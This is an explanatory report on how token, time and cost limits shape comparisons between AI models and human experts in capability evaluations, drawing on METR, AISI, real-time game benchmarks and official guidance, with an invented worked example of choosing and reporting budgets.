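A shared deadline gives a model and a human test taker the same amount of time, but they can do very different amounts of work in it. In 4.5 hours, one copy of a model that writes 80 tokens a second produces about 1.3 million tokens, while a student who wrote 40 words a minute without pausing would produce about 11,000 words.

A company can also run many copies at once. A hundred copies would do 450 hours of work and write about 130 million tokens before the same 4.5-hour deadline. If a person or another model then picks the best answer, the contest compares one student with the best of a hundred attempts. A contest result is therefore hard to interpret unless the company states how many attempts it ran and how it chose among them.

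People also get tired. Dębiak said he was "completely exhausted" after ten hours in 2025. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) barred submissions between 22:00 and 08:00, which gave people time to sleep. Unless another rule prevented it, the agent could have kept working overnight.

Other rules do make the contest more equal. Both human and AI contestants in the heuristic final had to wait at least five minutes between submissions. Without this rule, a fast agent could have learned much more than a person by trying small changes on AtCoder's tests. The final ranking also used new test data and counted only each contestant's last valid submission, so an agent couldn't win just because one of its many submissions happened to suit the earlier tests.

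AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) ranked contestants by points and used time only to break ties. An agent that solved the same problems as a person would therefore have ranked higher if it was faster. OpenAI's agent solved more problems than anyone else, so its win did not depend on the tie-break.

Someone who needs the best possible program by tomorrow evening can rely on these results as they stand, because only the deadline matters to them. The results are a weaker guide to how efficiently a model works, or what it could do for a user who can make only one attempt.

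### How METR uses human time

METR's time horizon doesn't put the model and the person on the same clock. METR measures how long each task takes people, then records how often a model succeeds at it. Kwa and colleagues fit this curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns the result into a probability of success between 0 and 1. If a task takes a person time h, that probability is 50%.

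The formula doesn't include the model's own working time. Kwa and colleagues estimated a 50% horizon of 110 minutes for o3, and found that models' 80% horizons are typically four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If the factor for o3 is five, β is about 0.86 with natural logarithms. The curve then predicts that o3 succeeds on 80% of tasks that take a person 22 minutes and on 22% of tasks that take eight hours.

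METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look up fewer things and often write a program in one go. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model worked for two hours.

METR limits the agents' tokens and time, and checks afterwards whether each model had enough tokens. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget until then, because the harness needed more tokens per action. The model's performance improved only modestly with tokens beyond the first 5 million. METR concluded that the models it compared were unlikely to benefit from larger budgets.

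This differs from AISI's results in cybersecurity, where a larger budget multiplied the horizon. The models, tasks and harnesses were all different, so the results don't contradict each other. METR's curves also reflect its own set-up. Some models' scores jumped at the end because the harness reminded them to submit when they had almost run out of tokens, which suggests they had usable work they hadn't yet submitted.

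Kwa and colleagues found that more than 80% of successful model runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would cost at $144 an hour, or less than about $14 for a one-hour task. With the same budget as a person, most of these runs could have used at least ten times as much computation, although the extra tokens might not have helped if scores had already levelled off.

### How METR timed people

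METR's human times come from three sets of tasks, and the conditions differed in ways that affect the comparison. One set, HCAST, contains software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Another, SWAA, contains single steps that take seconds, such as choosing which file to open.

| | HCAST | RE-Bench | SWAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | outside professionals | the same group of professionals | METR employees |
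| Instruction | reach a target score | get the highest score in eight hours | answer one question |
| AI tools | some not allowed | allowed | – |
| Human result used | time of successful attempts | average score after 7–9 hours | time of successful attempts |

The professionals had about five years of relevant experience on average. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid HCAST participants bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others.

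Kwa and colleagues report 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, of which 286 succeeded. They calculated the length of each HCAST task as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts only. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5 hours. METR (2026) says that using the ordinary average would make task lengths about 25% longer overall.

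### Whether people who gave up should count

Leaving out failed attempts can change a task's estimated length more than the choice of average does. Suppose two people finish in two and four hours, and a third gives up after eight. The geometric mean of the two successful times is about 2.8 hours. Counting the third attempt as eight hours would raise the mean to 4 hours, and the true figure would be higher still because that person would have needed more than eight hours to finish.

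The same issue arises when a model hits a token limit, but METR treats models and people differently. It counts a model's unfinished run as a failure, which lowers the model's horizon. It leaves people's unfinished attempts out when estimating how long a task takes, which makes the task look shorter and also lowers the model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and expect it to be largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded.

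They give two reasons for leaving the failures out. Measuring how people's success rises with time would take many more attempts, and many people failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of expertise. The payment scheme also encouraged people to guess quickly or give up on a hard task, because they could earn more by moving to another one.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the human test takers, counting their failures. It was about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. At 110 minutes, o3's horizon was longer, but Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low because of the incentives.

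METR measures models against the same success rate, such as 50%, regardless of task length, even though people also fail more often on longer tasks. The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that comparing models with people's actual success rates, imperfect as they are, gives a better picture of progress towards human-level work. On that basis, it suggests that models could match people's horizons in about 2026 or 2027.

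Whether to count people's failed attempts depends on why they failed. Someone who gives up because another task pays better is like a model that stops at a tight limit, and counting the attempt as a failure understates what the person can do. But if someone works for eight hours without finding the answer, they have shown a real limit, and excluding the attempt overstates what people can do. Kwa and colleagues saw people give up on tasks that seemed within their abilities, so at least some of the failures are of the first kind. Paying people enough to keep working on long tasks would help distinguish the two kinds of failure.

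### Experts, newcomers and missing measurements

The choice of people can matter even more than the treatment of failures. METR's contractors are skilled but new to each piece of software. When Kwa and colleagues asked contractors and maintainers to fix real problems in one of METR's own code bases, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81.

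Models' success rates on these repairs matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to two hours of a newcomer's work. If the same ratios held elsewhere, a maintainer could do that work in about 7 to 24 minutes. The comparison covers only a handful of repairs, but it shows that how well a model compares with professionals can depend on which professionals are chosen.

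Using newcomers makes tasks look longer, which raises the models' horizons. Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect, and nobody has measured how far the two cancel out. METR designs most of its tasks to need little background knowledge, so the gap between newcomers and experts should be smaller than it was on the repairs.

Few human measurements exist for the longest tasks. METR (2026) reports in its method update that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. It gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729 minutes. As models reach longer tasks, comparisons with people depend increasingly on estimates of how long people would take.

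Readers can judge such a comparison only if the tester describes the human participants and the test they took. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, calls for testers to report the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Testers should also report what resources the participants could use and how their test differed from the model's. Under the standard, a tester who makes no human comparison should explain why one would be inappropriate or impossible.

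### Do people and models find the same questions slow?

Timing people could also help a tester decide which questions need a large token budget. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda et al., 2025) compared the length of a model's reasoning with people's response times in four areas of reasoning. Within each kind of task, the model wrote more on the questions that took people longer, and it also wrote more on the kinds of task that took them longer overall.

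Part of such a match could come from question length, because a longer question takes people more time to read and may lead a model to write more, even if it isn't harder. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) examined this in questions that ask for the best explanation of something. Question length had a correlation of 0.67 with people's response times, so it accounted for about 45% of the variation (0.67²). After the researchers removed the effect of length from both the response times and the token counts, a clear relationship between the two remained for the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

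*Think Fast* (2026) ranked questions by how many reasoning tokens o3-mini used on them and by how accurately models answered them without written reasoning. The two rankings had a correlation of about −0.7, so models tended to do worse without written reasoning on questions that needed more of it. A low token cap is therefore likely to reduce a model's accuracy most on the questions that also take people longest.

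The correlation between how long people take and how many tokens models use doesn't show how many tokens correspond to a minute of human thought. It would be the same whether a model wrote 10 tokens or 1,000 for each second a person thinks. A tester who doubles the token limit on questions that take people twice as long may therefore get the proportions roughly right but still set every limit too low. The correlation also doesn't show that people and models solve the questions in the same way, since a hard problem can require more steps from almost any method.

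### Tasks where delay is a failure

In most benchmarks, the problem stays the same while the model thinks. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) contrasts these with real-time environments, which keep changing whether or not the agent acts. If a trader's program takes a minute to decide on a price that lasts a second, the decision is useless even if the reasoning was correct. These tasks resemble a speed test because acting in time is part of what the tester wants to measure.

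*Orak* (2025) shows that a running clock can lower a model's score. It tested three models on the strategy game StarCraft, first with the game paused while they thought and then with it running. At the easy level, all three had perfect scores in the paused game, but only GPT-4o did in the running game. At the hard level, all three scored zero in the running game.

GPT-4o mini took 19.6 seconds per step, GPT-4o took 27.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took 99.2. GPT-4o mini was the fastest but still lost its perfect score, so speed alone wasn't enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro could work out how to win at the easy level when the game was paused, but it was too slow to do so reliably when the game kept running. Its lower score in the running game is the better guide to how it would perform in live games.

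*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measured the trade-off between speed and planning in three games. The agent had to cross a busy road, steer a growing snake towards food or prepare meals with a partner. The game advanced after a fixed number of tokens, and if the agent hadn't chosen an action by then, it continued in the same direction or stood still.

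Counting tokens makes the test repeatable, because slow servers can't affect the result. At 80 tokens a second, the 8,000 tokens per step in one set of experiments correspond to 100 seconds. The tightest setting, 4,000 tokens, is 50 seconds, so even the fastest of these games would be slow for a person.

Wen and colleagues compared an agent that answered quickly at every step with one that reasoned for longer and planned several moves ahead. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quick agent's score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones, because it went for the nearest reward and ran into traps. The planning agent scored 0.92 when each step lasted 32,000 tokens and 0.05 when it lasted 4,000. It often found a good plan, but the game had changed by the time it finished. In one game, the snake moved while the agent was thinking, and the agent steered it into a wall.

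Forcing the planning model to stop reasoning early didn't solve the problem. When Wen and colleagues cut off DeepSeek R1's reasoning at the token limit, the model scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for DeepSeek V3, which answers without long reasoning. Most of the interrupted attempts produced no action.

A better design ran both kinds of agent at once. One model kept planning while another read the unfinished plan and chose an action before each step ended. This system scored 0.50 on the hard games and 0.58 under the tightest limit. Part of its advantage may come from the extra computation of running two models in parallel. But the large drop in the planning agent's score shows that extra computation helps only if it produces an action in time.

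An agent can also do its slow thinking before the game starts. In *The World Won't Wait* (2026), a teacher model tests corrections in paused games and writes instructions. A student model then follows them in live games without further input from the teacher. A low score in a live game can therefore reflect how the designers divided the work between planning and acting, as well as the model's speed.

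Serving a model faster can also raise its score on real-time tasks, though not always enough to match a faster model. If a provider served Gemini 2.5 Pro two and a half times as fast, each step in StarCraft would take about 40 seconds instead of 99, which is still longer than GPT-4o takes.

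## How evaluators can choose and report limits

The right limit depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. Nine countries and the European Union advise outside testers to decide why they are running a test before they design it (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026).

### Choosing a limit for the question

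Suppose a model solves 50% of a set of tasks when an attempt costs $2, 60% when it costs $10 and 62% when it costs $40. A government agency that wants to know what a well-funded attacker could do with the model should use the 62% result. It should also try larger budgets, because the score was still rising.

A company that wants to buy the work has to weigh the extra successes against their cost. If a solved task is worth V dollars, an attempt that costs x dollars has a net value of:

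net value = V × (success rate at x) − x

If a success is worth $100 to the company, the net values of spending $2, $10 and $40 per attempt are $48, $50 and $22, so it should spend $10. If a success is worth $20, it should spend $2, and if a success is worth $5,000, it should spend $40. METR describes this kind of calculation in a July 2026 review of ways to measure agents' ability. Testers can't do the calculation for every reader, because readers value a success differently, but they can publish the score at each budget.

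If a manager needs a repair within an hour, the limit should be an hour of real time, on the servers and with the tools that the manager would have. If the model would replace a person, its average success rate may not be enough to judge it by. METR points out that raising the success rate from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than raising it from 40% to 45%.

Budgets of tens of millions of tokens can be realistic for long tasks, because those tasks are expensive for people too. AISI cites MirrorCode, a test by Epoch AI in which a model has to rebuild an existing program from scratch. One recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on the test and made progress on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. At the average price in the earlier programming example, about $0.82 per million tokens, a billion tokens cost about $820. That would pay for less than six hours of an engineer's time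 at $144 an hour. AISI adds that falling prices will make large budgets affordable for more people.

Whether a budget is realistic also depends on who would spend it, since a state can spend a thousand dollars per task much more easily than a student can. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must test each model with methods that match both its expected use and the capabilities of people who might misuse it.

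### Matching models with people

Giving AI agents and human experts the same number of hours is the simplest rule, and it is the right one when only the deadline matters. However, it ignores how many copies of the model ran and what they cost. The result can also depend on the number of hours. On RE-Bench, the agents led after two hours and the experts led after eight. Testers who use this rule should therefore compare agents and experts at more than one time limit.

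Giving people and AI systems the same amount of money accounts for extra copies of a system, since a hundred copies cost a hundred times as much as one. METR says that this budget should include every cost, such as the computation an agent uses to run experiments. However, the result changes with wages and prices. The comparison is also not very informative at small budgets, because $10 pays for an average attempt at one of AISI's cybersecurity tasks but only about four minutes of a person's work at $144 an hour.

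METR proposes summarising how an agent compares with people by the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as a person with the same budget. It calls this the expenditure horizon and warns that the figure is unstable when the agent's and people's scores rise at similar rates. Suppose an agent leads by 4 points at $100, and each tenfold increase in the budget adds 10 points for the agent and 12 for people. People catch up after two tenfold increases, at $10,000. If the agent's lead at $100 were actually 5 points, people would catch up at about $32,000, so a one-point error in the lead roughly triples the horizon.

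The expenditure horizon also has no finite value if the agent is ahead at every budget. METR suggests that testers can then compare the cost of reaching a fixed score. If people need $400 to reach it and the agent needs $20, the agent is 20 times cheaper. This works only if both people and the agent can reach the score.

A tester can instead let the model and the person each work until their scores level off. This comes closest to comparing what they can do, because neither loses points to the limit. But on a hard project a person's score may take weeks to level off, which few testers can pay for, and METR notes that some scores never do. The comparison also leaves out speed and cost, so a model whose score levels off in an hour could get the same result as a person whose score levels off after a month.

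Reporting full curves for both sides lets readers apply any of these rules. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Brown argues that a single number hides both how capable models are and trends that matter for safety. He proposes plotting performance against computation, and updating benchmarks and developers' safety frameworks to account for realistic heavy use.

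The main drawback of full curves is the cost of testing people. Evaluators need a new group for each limit, since nobody can attempt the same task twice as if it were new. A curve is also harder to use than a single score when a law or company policy needs a threshold. A reasonable compromise is to measure a full curve for the model and test people at two or three limits, near the point where the two sets of scores are likely to cross.

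### Setting the limit

Evaluators should begin with a pilot on a few tasks, including some of the longest, because a tight limit affects those first. The pilot should allow far more tokens and time than the model is likely to need. Evaluators can then plot the score against the budget and find the point where doubling the budget barely raises the score. Plotting the longest tasks separately helps, because their scores may still be rising when the average is flat.

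The limit should be well above the point where scores level off, because the number of tokens an agent uses can vary up to thirtyfold between runs of the same task. Terminal-Bench similarly set limits that the strongest models almost never reached. Evaluators can also set each task's limit roughly in proportion to the time the task takes a person.

Sometimes scores keep rising as the budget grows, without levelling off. Kapoor and colleagues wrote in a 2025 paper, quoted by METR, that there is "seemingly no limit" to how much computation can raise accuracy. Their example, AlphaCode, solved almost no programming problems on its first try, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. The tester then has no natural stopping point, but can choose the largest budget that the relevant user or attacker could afford. The report should give the score at that budget as a lower bound, together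 with the rate of increase, which for AlphaCode was about 5 points per tenfold increase in tries between 1,000 and a million.

The tester also has to decide what to tell the model about its limit. METR recommends telling both people and agents their budget and how the tester will score them. In July, it considered the size of the effect of stating a limit unclear. In the later aircraft-design experiment, Opus 5.5 scored 14 points higher with a longer stated deadline, which shows that the effect can be large. When the aim is to find out what a model can do, the pilot should include runs with a generous stated limit and runs with no stated limit. The report should quote the exact wording used to tell the model about its limit.

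The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to choose prompts and settings using tasks that don't count toward the final score. Otherwise, the settings may suit the scored tasks in particular and make the model look better than it is. As a starting point, the network suggests using two to five tasks for exploration, then 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. On a benchmark of 89 tasks, that would leave only about 18 to 27 for the final score, so testers with a small benchmark would do better to tune on tasks from outside it.

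### Running and reporting the test

Testers should count correct, wrong and unfinished attempts separately. Yang and colleagues grade whatever an agent has produced, even if it hit a limit, and record how each run ended. They count a missing answer as wrong. They retry an attempt a limited number of times after an infrastructure fault, but never because the model failed, since that would give the model extra chances.

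A tester comparing several models should grade them all in the same way. The network allows prompts and settings to differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing older and newer models over the same wide range of budgets. A tester can do both by plotting each model's results at the effort setting where it performs best and giving all the models the same maximum budget.

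Price per token is a poor basis for matching models, because a model with a higher token price can cost less per task. Yang and colleagues compared DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Claude Opus 5.5, which costs about 17 times as much per output token. On 60 mathematics problems, Flash wrote three answers and chose one, scoring 86.7% at $0.176 per problem. Opus answered once and scored 95.0% at $0.103. On 100 programming tasks, with one attempt each, Flash scored 99% at $0.013 per task and Opus scored 93% at $0.028.

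Repeated runs separate stable abilities from lucky successes. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two of five attempts. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task has a 41% chance of at least one success in five attempts, but only an 8% chance of two or more.

The report should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the test and apply the result to their own budget:

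- the model version, the company that served it, the effort setting and the harness
- every limit on tokens, steps and time, including which tokens count
- what the model knew about its limits and how many answers it could submit
- the shares of correct, wrong and unfinished attempts at several budgets
- the number of attempts per task and the statistical uncertainty
- the tokens, time and money that the attempts used

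Evaluators need to report how much a system actually used because a budget is only a maximum. Yang and colleagues gave two of their methods the same maximum number of output tokens, but on mathematics with Flash, one method cost $0.176 per problem and the other cost $0.096. The company that serves the model also matters because, as the network notes, the same model can have materially different capabilities when different providers run it.

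### An invented evaluation

In this invented example, a company wants to know whether a model could take over program repairs from its contractors. The tester chooses 100 repairs and runs the model five times on each at high effort, without telling it the limit. The budget counts all tokens, which cost $1 per million. The tester starts with a cap of 10 million tokens.

The model scores 57% by 5 million tokens and 60% by 10 million. Doubling the tokens therefore adds 3 points, and dividing by log10(2), or 0.301, gives a plateau measure of about 10 points per tenfold increase. This is ten times the threshold that McFadyen and colleagues use. The cap stopped 16% of attempts, so the 60% is a lower bound under this protocol, and the score without the cap could be anywhere from 60% to 76%.

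The tester therefore raises the cap to 40 million tokens and continues the 80 unfinished attempts from where they stopped. Restarting only those attempts from scratch would bias the result, because only tasks whose attempts ran out of tokens would get a second chance. The table shows the results at each cap.

| Cap in tokens | Correct | Wrong | Unfinished | Cost of 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
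| 5 million | 57.0% | 19.0% | 24.0% | $1,500 |
| 10 million | 60.0% | 24.0% | 16.0% | $2,000 |
| 20 million | 65.8% | 30.2% | 4.0% | $2,500 |
| 40 million | 66.0% | 32.0% | 2.0% | $2,800 |

The last doubling added one success in 500 attempts, so the plateau measure has fallen to about 0.7. The score without a cap is now between 66% and 68%. The original 60% underestimated the model's single-attempt score with ample tokens by at least 6 points.

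The company's contractors charge $100 an hour. The tester randomly assigns them to a limit of one hour or four hours and tells them which one they have. For each repair, one contractor works under each limit. The model processes about 10 million tokens an hour, so the two limits correspond to about 10 million and 40 million tokens. Because the contractors know their deadline, the tester runs the model again, telling it the same deadlines. Suppose its scores stay the same.

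| | One hour | Four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors, score | 40% | 80% |
| Model, score | 60% | 66% |
| Contractors, cost per attempt | $100 | $400 |
| Model, cost per attempt | $4.00 | $5.60 |

The model leads the contractors by 20 points with a one-hour deadline but trails them by 14 with four hours. Even if the five attempts at a repair are no more informative than one, the 95% intervals for these leads are about 6 to 34 points and 2 to 26 points, so neither lead is likely to be due to chance. If the contractors' score rises evenly with the logarithm of time, they match the model after about two and a half hours. That figure is a guess from two time limits, and a third group with a two-hour limit would test it.

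The cost comparison depends on whether the company can recognise a correct repair. Suppose the model solved 78 of the 100 repairs at least once in its five attempts at the 40-million-token cap. Five attempts cost $28. A company with reliable tests could get nearly the contractors' four-hour success rate for 7% of the price. Without such tests, it would have to rely on a single attempt with a 66% chance of being right.

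The company should use the model for urgent repairs and for any repair it can test automatically. It should keep the contractors for repairs that are hard to check and can wait four hours. If the tester had published only the 60% result at 10 million tokens, the company would not have known how much a larger budget helps or that people overtake the model when they have more time.

### The cost of large budgets

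Some testers can't afford large budgets, but cost often rises proportionally much less than the cap. In the invented example, raising the cap from 10 million to 40 million tokens added only 40% to the cost, because most attempts finished before reaching the lower cap. All the model runs together cost $7,600, compared with $50,000 for the contractors. The cost would rise more on a task such as The Last Ones, where a model may use most of its budget on every attempt.

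Evaluators could use less compute by predicting results at large budgets from short runs. AISI is developing methods for this but still lists it as an open question. Simply extending the curve can produce large errors. On OWE-Bench, extending Fable 5.2's gains at the shortest time limits would have predicted a score of about 24% at the full limit, less than half its actual score. On a benchmark where scores soon level off, the same method would predict too high a score.

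Continuing a random sample of the unfinished attempts is safer than extending the curve. In the invented example, the tester could have continued 20 of the 80 unfinished attempts, for about $200 instead of $800. If 8 of the 20 had succeeded, the estimated score would have been 60 + 0.4 × 16 = 66.4%, with a sampling margin of error of about 3.4 points either way. To do this, the tester only needs to save the state of each unfinished attempt.

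A tester who lacks the resources for even that can still publish the low-budget score as a lower bound, along with the share of unfinished attempts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open whether evaluations that use less computation count as good practice. Such evaluations are adequate for ranking similar models on short tasks, but they can't support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability if many of its attempts hit the limit.

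### What official bodies and developers do

Official guidance increasingly covers inference compute but leaves the size of the budget to the tester. The EU code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Companies that sign it recognise that risk assessment should take account of the reasonably foreseeable computing resources available when people use the model. The Future of Life Institute reports that the code also requires them to minimise under-elicitation, the failure to bring out abilities that a model has. One of the code's examples of how to do this is adapting the amount of computation.

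These requirements are a reason not to set a low cap on a test for dangerous abilities. If a company's model is still improving when it hits the cap, and attackers would have the resources to continue, the company has probably not minimised under-elicitation. However, a requirement that doesn't specify a number leaves room for dispute about how high the cap should be.

In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a preliminary draft of voluntary practices for evaluating language models and agents, and invited comments until the end of March (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). According to one of the comments, The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), the draft covers agents' budgets in tokens, time and cost, and when to stop an open-ended task.

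The international network based its own guidance on the NIST draft. The network tells testers to report reasoning effort and to set it according to the purpose of the test. The guidance does not cover tests of agents, although it says that many of the same practices apply. This is a considerable gap, because token budgets and timeouts have their largest effects in tests of agents.

AISI is working on a more specific standard, which it calls "minimum informative budgets". To find one, AISI checks whether the number of tasks a model can solve has stopped rising as the budget grows. This would let a tester distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that ran out of tokens. But a model can become more reliable after that number stops rising, so a budget large enough to show what it can do may still understate how often it succeeds. The number can also stop rising because the benchmark has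 no harder tasks left.

Developers have also begun to adapt their tests. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison of eight developers cites cybersecurity tests with flexible token limits, and results based on five attempts in tests involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

METR reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026, compares it with people on a series of AI research tasks. For each task, the card gives the score a person reached after a set time, such as 8 or 40 hours. A tester can count the model as passing if it beats that score. This method is easy to understand and needs only one human measurement per task. But beating an 8-hour score doesn't show whether the person would have overtaken the model by the tenth hour, and the meaning of a pass depends on how much computation the model used.
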